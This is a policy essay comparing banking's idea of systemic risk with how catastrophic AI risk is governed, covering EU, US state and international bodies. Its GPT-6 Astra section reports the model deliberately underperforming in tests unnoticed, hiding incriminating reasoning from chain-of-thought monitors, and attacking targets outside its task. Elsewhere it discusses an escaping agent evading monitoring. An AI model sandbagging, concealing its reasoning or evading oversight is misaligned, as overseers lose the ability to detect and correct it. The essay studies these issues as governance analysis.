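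Suppose a company gives a few hundred people early access to a powerful model, and one of them uses it to make a pathogen. The EU's Code treats this as a systemic risk that the provider has to assess. The report would classify it as malicious use instead, and hardly anybody has the model. Now suppose a cheap, unremarkable model puts a million bookkeepers out of work. The report would call this systemic, but a provider could argue that it falls outside the Act's definition because less advanced models can do the same.

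The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the three groups but reduces the systemic group to two risks: labour market disruption and the loss of human autonomy. Autonomy declines when, for example, people come to trust a model's answers without checking them. The report notes in a footnote that the AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently.

| Risk | 2025 report | 2026 report | EU Code of Practice |
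|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Malicious use | Malicious use | Specified systemic risk |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Malfunction | Specified systemic risk |
| Job losses | Systemic | Systemic | Not specified |
| Reliance of many organizations on a few models | Systemic | No separate section | Not specified |
| Bias | Malfunction | No separate section | Not specified |

The reliance of many organizations on a few models is the closest of these to the banking concept. The 2025 report warned that if hospitals and banks all used the same few systems, one bug could disrupt them simultaneously, which is an example of common exposure. The 2026 edition has no section on it, probably because the experts chose to focus on emerging risks from the most advanced models and leave broader social effects to others.

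The report's categories can also separate related dangers. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first edition, points out that reliability is not the same as safety. A hiring model that works as designed has not malfunctioned, but if every employer adopts it, the same applicants may be rejected everywhere.

These differences could cause practical misunderstandings. If two governments agreed to exchange data on systemic risks, an EU official might send the results of virology tests and receive employment statistics in return. Readers can misunderstand research in the same way. Uuk and colleagues used the AI Act's definition in their survey of 76 experts, so the support they found for independent audits is little evidence of how to deal with systemic risks in the Safety Reports' sense.

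### How the Financial Stability Board works

Financial authorities from rival countries share a definition of systemic risk and a list of systemically important banks. They do much of this work through the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 leaders set up in April 2009 to replace a smaller forum. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G20 and a few other financial centres, along with the IMF, the BIS and standard-setting bodies such as the Basel Committee, but not private banks.

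The Board decides by consensus, and its decisions have no legal force. In 2015, for example, it agreed that the largest banks should eventually have capital and loss-absorbing debt worth at least 18 percent of their risk-weighted assets. The rule became binding in each country only when that country wrote it into law.

Members use peer review to hold one another to such agreements. Officials from several countries examine how another country supervises its banks, or how all the members have carried out one reform, and publish their findings. A finance ministry that has ignored a standard has to explain why to colleagues whose cooperation it will need later.

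This pressure has limits. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which runs similar reviews, judged the EU's bank capital rules "materially non-compliant" with its standards. One reason was that the EU exempted many derivatives contracts with ordinary companies from a capital charge, an exemption it kept after the review.

The Board also monitors new risks. For instance, it collects data on lenders outside the banking system because they can suffer runs without being subject to bank rules. Every November it publishes a list of about 30 of the world's systemically important banks, including American and Chinese ones, based on the Basel Committee's scores. National supervisors then apply the extra capital requirements. The Board does not lend money or rescue institutions. When Credit Suisse was failing in 2023, the Swiss authorities had to find the money and the buyer.

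### Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal

In *The AI power paradox* (August 2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed governing AI on the model of the Financial Stability Board. They called the approach "technoprudential", after macroprudential supervision. Bremmer's consulting firm, Eurasia Group, describes the aim as finding and reducing systemic risks to global stability before they occur, without stifling innovation. The system at risk here is the international order, so "systemic risk" has a different meaning than in the AI Act or the Safety Reports.

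GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI … before it's too late* describes the three institutions in the plan. A scientific panel like the one on climate change would establish the facts. An arrangement like arms control would let countries such as the United States and China check each other's conduct. A Geotechnology Stability Board would deal with disruptions, as financial authorities do in finance. Eurasia Group and GZERO Media belong to the same group of companies, so these accounts are not independent assessments of the idea.

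GZERO Media's *The AI power paradox* describes a board in which governments and technology companies respond together to dangerous disruptions. The Financial Stability Board, on which it is modeled, has no private banks as members and leaves emergencies to national authorities. Responding to emergencies is very different from writing standards by consensus, because an AI board would need people who could shut down servers or warn hospitals within hours.

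Bremmer and Suleyman wanted companies involved because they believed that technology firms now hold powers that used to belong to states. This is a fair reason to consult them, since governments could hardly contain a runaway model without its developer's help. But involving companies would also give them a say in rules meant to restrain them. Suleyman had an obvious interest, because he was running the AI developer Inflection at the time. Inflection supported the voluntary code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, which cited his essay.

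In December 2023, *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) presented five principles for governing AI in the IMF's magazine. It observed that climate policy has one overriding objective, cutting emissions, whereas AI governance "is not just one problem". This somewhat weakens its own comparison with finance, where authorities argue about methods but broadly agree on what stability would look like. An AI board would have to handle terrorism, elections and escaped AI agents, which call for different experts and often different ministries.

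The UN's advisory body on AI, which included Bremmer, also suggested a "techno-prudential" model in its interim report of December 2023. The scientific panel is the part of the plan that has come closest to being carried out, since the UN General Assembly created one with 40 members in August 2025. A month before the Bremmer and Suleyman essay, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had proposed a rival design with four kinds of institution, which would separately build scientific consensus, make rules, spread the benefits of the technology and research safety.

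The claim that companies now rival states has also met resistance. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) describes states responding to the power of technology firms by trying to regain control over digital technology. Governments with that aim may not want to share a board with the firms. However, they depend on chips, data and engineers from other countries, so none can easily stop cooperating altogether.

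### What finance had

When the Financial Stability Board began work, its members had decades of data. The BIS had been collecting figures on international lending since the 1970s, and supervisors could order banks to hand over their records. Governments know much less about AI. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a gap, often widest before release, between what companies know about their models and what they tell governments. Public testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute narrow the gap, but they depend heavily on companies for access.

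Governments and the OECD have taken small steps towards common monitoring. At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed that they might share information about models, monitor incidents and create tests together. Since 2025, the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the Hiroshima code. The companies report on themselves, so their answers are closer to a bank's annual report than to an inspection.

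Standards for AI are further behind. A Chinese and an American supervisor examining the same bank under the Basel rules would calculate roughly similar capital ratios. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, each describing its own plans. Even the thresholds for the most advanced models differ. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 but not the threshold of 10^26 in California's law on frontier models.

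Whether countries share an interest in stability is harder to judge. According to GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence*, the United States, China and Europe cooperate on finance despite their conflicts because the financial system is too important to let it break. This reasoning fits some AI dangers, such as an engineered pandemic or an agent that had escaped onto the internet, which would spread across borders. But a government may believe that a lead in AI brings military power, and fear losing that lead if it slows down or reveals test results. The 2025 report warned that governments might neglect risk management for this reason.

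The financial authorities' interests also differed at first. In the 1980s, American and British banks complained that Japanese competitors could lend more cheaply because they held less capital. The United States and Britain agreed on common capital rules in January 1987, which put pressure on Japan to join, and the first Basel rules followed in 1988. Countries that control a large market can therefore create some of the common interest themselves. This would be much harder in AI, where the United States and China each have leading developers and a large market.

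On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

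The incident channel meets a need that both governments share. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, both governments would want to establish quickly that it was not a deliberate attack. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline is useful even between governments that share no data, standards or definitions, so the agreement is weak evidence that an AI version of the Financial Stability Board is achievable.

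### A danger to manage or an enemy to defeat

Calling a danger a systemic risk also affects which responses seem natural. Scholars of international relations use "securitization" for the process in which leaders justify emergency measures by presenting something as a threat to a community's survival. In *Securitisation and 'Riskification'*, Olaf Corry (2012) argued that climate politics often works differently. Leaders "riskify" a problem when they present it as a set of conditions that make harm possible. They then try to change those conditions and make society more resilient, work they expect to continue indefinitely.

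A government that learns of a group planning an attack with an AI model can treat the danger as an enemy, by finding the group and arresting it. If the problem is that millions of people have access to a model that could help with such an attack, there is nobody in particular to arrest. The government can require safeguards, monitor how people use the model and stockpile vaccines, but it can never eliminate the danger. Macroprudential supervisors likewise try to make financial crises rarer and milder without expecting to abolish them.

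This vocabulary may make cooperation easier because American and Chinese officials can use it to discuss how to keep agents inside their test environments without either side calling the other a threat. Finance ministries also know it and have institutions that use it. The proposal's supporters also hope that technoprudential institutions would ease tension between the two countries.

The same calm could make a grave danger look routine. Bank supervisors accept that some banks will fail, and might be satisfied with a 0.5 percent chance of a serious crisis each year. An official who applied that standard to the loss of control over AI would accept an almost 10 percent chance of it over 20 years (1 − 0.995²⁰). The language of management can also draw a government's attention away from stopping people who do intend harm, such as terrorists.

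Corry did not regard riskification as a milder form of securitization, and managing a danger indefinitely can involve very strict rules. Regulators manage the risk of nuclear accidents permanently and still shut down reactors that fail to meet safety standards. The 0.5 percent figure is a choice about how much risk to tolerate, and regulators can use banking's vocabulary without adopting it. The worry is that officials might adopt banking's tolerance for risk along with its vocabulary.

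### Whether the wording makes a difference

The international agreements give little support to the claim that financial vocabulary helps governments cooperate. China joined the Bletchley declaration, which warns of catastrophe, and agreed to a dialogue that the Americans named after superintelligence. These agreements show that governments can cooperate, at least on paper, while using alarming language. The Hiroshima code does mention systemic risks, but it came from the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China, so China's absence is not evidence that the phrase kept it away.

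The Financial Stability Board's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, was already discussing systemic risk in 1999, but China was not a member. China joined in 2009, after the financial crisis had shown how far losses could spread. Experience of the damage probably did more to widen cooperation than the term "systemic risk", which had been available for a decade.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as an existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Wording can therefore change how seriously people take a danger. But the experiments did not test the phrase "systemic risk", and the participants were members of the public, who may react differently from officials.

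Researchers could test this more directly by giving officials from several countries the same facts about a dangerous model, labeled "systemic risk" for half of them and "catastrophic risk" for the rest. The researchers could then compare how much danger each group would accept and how much information it would share with a rival government.

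## Where the financial concept fits catastrophic AI risk and where it does not

An AI disaster could be so unlike a banking crisis that methods for preventing one would be useless against the other, whether officials call the risk "systemic" or "catastrophic". Five claimed differences support this view, and each is partly right but has a counterexample.

### Five differences from a banking crisis

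A bank's failure becomes a crisis through its interaction with other banks, which have lent to it, own the same assets or rely on the same nervous depositors. One AI model might be enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a highly infectious virus, but the virus would do most of its damage by spreading from person to person. Similarly, an attack on one hospital's computers becomes a national emergency only if hundreds of hospitals run the same software. Interaction therefore matters in both kinds of disaster, but in an AI catastrophe it may happen entirely outside the AI industry, so a supervisor who knew every link between AI models could still miss it.

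A banking crisis can harm people who have no savings or debts, just as an AI model can harm people who have never used AI. A builder, for example, can lose his job because his customers cannot get mortgages, and the EU's 2010 definition of systemic risk covers this kind of harm to the real economy. In finance, however, the harm reaches the builder through banks that are already in trouble, so supervisors can look for warnings in the banks' losses and borrowing costs. An AI provider's accounts may contain no such warning, because the company can be making record profits when its model helps a terrorist.

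The worst AI outcomes would be harder to reverse than a bank failure, but in most cases the contrast between finance and AI is less clear. The economists Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena found in 2008 that countries rarely make up the output they lose in a financial crisis, while a company can often restore a hacked database from a backup. Hacker and colleagues also list potential irreversibility as a common feature of systemic risk in definitions from finance, nuclear safety and complexity science. In the worst AI cases, however, governments could not bring back the dead, and might never regain control of a model that had copied itself around the world, whereas they can put new capital into a failed bank. Bank supervisors have improved their rules after each crisis, but nobody could accept learning this way if the first failure might kill millions of people. AI safeguards also cannot absorb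 a loss that nobody foresaw, as bank capital can.

Banking crises are common enough to study. Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia counted 151 systemic ones worldwide between 1970 and 2017, about three a year. They counted a crisis as systemic if the banking system was in serious distress and the government intervened heavily. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and a period without one is only weak evidence that the risk is low. At the 95 percent confidence level, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only an annual probability above 26 percent, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

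The record of 151 banking crises is less helpful than its size suggests, because few were as large or as international as that of 2008. Engineers can estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by studying the steps that would lead to it. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI agent to escape from a test, evade monitoring and break into a power grid, and each step has a 1 in 100 chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in a million. But a model capable of escaping may also be capable of the other two steps. If one escape in ten leads to both, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Near misses such as July's attack on Hugging Face help in estimating the chance of escape. The overall risk depends mostly on how often safeguards fail together, and macroprudential supervisors ask the same kind of question about banks.

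The last difference is that attackers, and perhaps capable models, adapt on purpose, while markets react. If a company has secured 99 of the 100 ways into its network, a random fault will rarely affect the remaining one, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Finance has deliberate opponents too. Speculators sold the pound in September 1992 expecting to profit by forcing Britain to abandon its exchange rate, and some German banks gave supervisors risk estimates that were too low.

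The evidence about models is less clear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade them, so the result shows that it can do this, not that it is inclined to. Motives also differ. A bank that cheats its supervisor still needs the financial system to survive, whereas a terrorist may want to destroy as much as possible, and a capital surcharge will not deter them.

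### Losing control gradually

The financial concept fits much better if people lose control of AI slowly, through many systems at once. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. In the decisive version, which most of the literature discusses, a very powerful AI system causes one abrupt disaster. In the accumulative version, smaller disruptions weaken society for years until a further event causes a collapse.

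Kasirzadeh borrowed her method from systems analysis, which researchers have also used to study financial shocks. She traced how a small disturbance spreads through connections, grows through feedback and pushes a system past a tipping point. Her imagined world of 2040 has several problems, none of which would end civilization alone: fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

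Suppose a society can survive a shock of up to 10. AI-related damage lowers that limit by 1 a year, and repairs restore 0.6 a year. After 11 years, the limit is 5.6. A shock of 6, which the society could have survived at the start, would now destroy it. Similarly, in the 2008 crisis, the first losses on American subprime mortgages were small compared with the damage that followed, because banks had little capital and relied on short-term loans.

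In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described a slower process that needs no final shock. They argued that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. For over a century, about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need obedient soldiers. If AI does most of this work, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want.

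This can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to a faster competitor, so each company has a good reason to hand more decisions to AI. Crockett described the same problem among banks. In a recession, each bank acts prudently by lending less, but together they make the recession worse.

Remedies can also create new weaknesses. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil-rich states that can ignore their citizens because they hardly need to tax them. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has remained a democracy since it became a major oil producer, so strong institutions may protect people if they exist before the money arrives.

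Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticized both papers for treating technology as the force that drives society. He objected that their feedback loops only make things worse, and that people slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the numerical example, the collapse depends on repairs staying at 0.6 a year. If the damage alarmed voters after five years and they demanded enough action to raise repairs to 1 a year, the limit would stay at 8, and the society would survive the shock of 6.

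Jedlička used a self-fulfilling bank run to show that beliefs can change what happens. Expectations about AI could likewise cause strikes, new laws or political conflict long before AI takes most jobs. He thought the most consequential disruptions might come from such reactions as well as from AI itself.

His criticism makes both scenarios less convincing as forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist, and replied that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. That reply is more persuasive once people have lost much of their bargaining power than early on, when they still have jobs and votes. Both papers identify a danger worth monitoring even if its probability is unknown.

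A macroprudential approach would suit that monitoring because the danger comes from AI's total influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly places much of the work downstream of developers, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can meet their basic needs.

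The financial concept fits Kasirzadeh's scenario better than it fits gradual disempowerment. Her scenario ends in a breakdown, as the financial definition requires. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, GDP could keep rising and every bank could stay solvent while people lost their influence. Bank supervisors know that good figures can hide growing danger during a lending boom, but they eventually see the losses, whereas disempowerment might never produce an event that anyone would call a crisis.

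### Two ways to regulate GPT-6 Astra

A single model can raise both kinds of concern. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that rating, which the company had never given a model before. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

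Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, because the model might have seen the answers to the first test in training. On the new test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it found a way to take control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a web page. OpenAI ran these assessments itself, but a company would have little reason to invent a result that obliged it to restrict its own product.

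A macroprudential supervisor would start by identifying organizations that could be hit together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same browser, and its maker publishes a fix for a flaw. Attackers can study the fix to learn how to exploit the flaw on computers that have not been updated. If that takes them three days and 70 percent of the hospitals have updated by then, 300 are still vulnerable. If a model like Astra cuts the time to three hours and only 5 percent have updated by then, 950 are vulnerable. The supervisor would want faster updates, more varied software, and hospitals that could treat patients without their computers for a few days.

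The supervisor would also ask who relies on Astra for defence. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions first, and more defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may block legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. If hundreds of security teams depended on the model, one bad update to its filters could interrupt them all at once.

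A regulator of hazardous technology would start with the model and ask whether OpenAI could control it. Nuclear operators write a safety case setting out the argument and evidence that a plant is acceptably safe. Kierans and colleagues think developers could adapt this method to AI. They also recommend learning from aviation, where the software standard DO-178C requires documentation that lets auditors trace a program's development. Aircraft engineers can show which lines of code carry out a requirement and which tests check them. Because AI developers cannot identify the parameters that make a model refuse a request, their case for its safety has to rest more heavily on tests.

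In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the company gave the models very hard tasks and left security systems nearby that they could attack instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of cases and Astra in none.

The second result is hard to reconcile with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used different set-ups, and both ran without the usual cyber safeguards. A regulator should find out why the results differ before relying on either.

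It would also check whether the safeguards were independent. OpenAI relies first on training Astra to respect its limits, and then on monitors that check its actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works). But the company found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the training failed, the monitors might be less likely to catch the problem, as in the example of a model clever enough both to escape and to evade monitoring.

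OpenAI published this finding although it made the company's safeguards look weaker. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A regulator that punished a company for every bad test result could encourage the same habit.

The hazardous-technology approach also covers the time before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) connects the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra with an urgent need for better containment at every stage of training. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and restarted its large run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements. The company itself decided when those requirements were good enough, whereas a nuclear operator ordered to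 shut down a reactor needs the regulator's permission to restart it.

For Astra, the hazardous-technology questions come first because they determine whether anyone should train or run the model. The macroprudential questions become more important as other developers catch up. A regulator can inspect every nuclear reactor in a country but cannot find every copy of a model whose weights are public. Once such a model could do what Astra does, hospitals would need protection no matter how careful OpenAI was.

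### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate the most advanced AI models, use the term "catastrophic risk" rather than borrowing "systemic risk" from banking. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

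New York's bill originally used the term "critical harm", which the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then amended its law to match California's definition, and the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). The table compares the two laws with the AI Act. It draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amendment published by the New York State Senate, and the starting date in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

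| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Harm to people | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | Same | No number |
| Damage to property | More than $1 billion in one incident | Same, but falls in share value do not count | No number |
| What the model does | Gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades control | Same | Any harm that meets the three conditions in Article 3 |
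| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Presumption above 10^25 |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

Under both state laws, harm to people or damage to property counts if it is large enough and the model contributed materially to it by doing one of the listed things. The threshold is numerical, so companies and courts have a definite standard to apply. After a cyberattack, investigators can count the injured and add up the damage without deciding whether society as a whole has suffered. Developers can also assess the same kind of event, which makes their reports easier to compare.

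The threshold does not account for probability, however. Both laws require the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but neither sets a minimum probability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that kills 40 people, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one that kills 60. The first would cause 4 deaths on average and the second 0.006, yet only the second could count as a catastrophic risk. The threshold also puts an accident that kills 60 people in the same category as human extinction.

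Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition would exclude ten separate accidents that each killed 40 people. It would also exclude a gradual loss of human influence, or an election distorted by false claims. The EU definition can cover the election and perhaps the ten accidents, but it leaves a provider more room to dispute its meaning.

Both state laws exclude information from a model if people can get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This resembles the moderate reading of the EU definition, which depends on how much the most advanced models add to a risk. But under the state laws, the comparison is only with non-AI sources, so a dangerous recipe available only from AI models could still count in California even if every older model also provided it. In the EU, by contrast, the provider of the newest model could argue that its model had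 added nothing.

New York's definition excludes lost share value, so it does not cover market panics. If a cyberattack destroys $200 million worth of data and reduces the victim's share value by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts. California's law defines property as tangible or intangible and has no such exclusion, so a lawyer there could try to include the $5 billion. Although New York did not adopt a financial definition, it gave the job of overseeing AI developers to an office in its Department of Financial Services and made the developers pay for it.

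Precise thresholds don't necessarily make a law strict. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, that is 0.0025 percent of revenue, compared with up to 3 percent under the AI Act. But New York and California both require large developers to report on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Whether the AI Act applies before a model's release is less certain, so the state laws are clearer about the period in which OpenAI paused its training.

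### Alignment and control in the EU's rules

Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, objected that the Act includes AI safety researchers' concerns but does not adopt their main concepts. She named alignment (getting a model to pursue what people intend), control, and corrigibility (a model letting people correct it or switch it off). She also argued that the Act treats systemic risk as a technical property of models, and so does not account for the institutions that affect whether harm occurs.

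The first part of her objection is too strong. Recital 110 mentions control problems that arise when a model is not aligned with human intent. Loss of control is also one of the four risks that the Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess. The Code describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment, deception and the model's resistance to having its goals changed. This covers all three of Khutsishvili's concepts, although it does not use the word "corrigibility".

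Khutsishvili could reply that listing a danger is different from knowing how to prevent it. Researchers have no agreed way to confirm that a model is aligned, and the Code cannot supply one. Still, a law can reasonably set a goal and leave the method open while the science develops, provided someone competent checks the results. The Code is also voluntary, so a provider that has not signed it could interpret the Act's brief reference to control more narrowly.

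Her point about institutions is stronger. The Code's category covers losing control of a model, whereas in gradual disempowerment every model might do exactly what its user asks. Suppose banks, courts and tax offices replace most of their staff with obedient AI models from several companies. Each provider could truthfully report that it can shut down its own model. But if all the providers shut their models down, payments and trials would stop, and there might be too few trained people left to take over. No provider could discover this danger by testing its own model, because it depends on how many institutions have replaced their staff.
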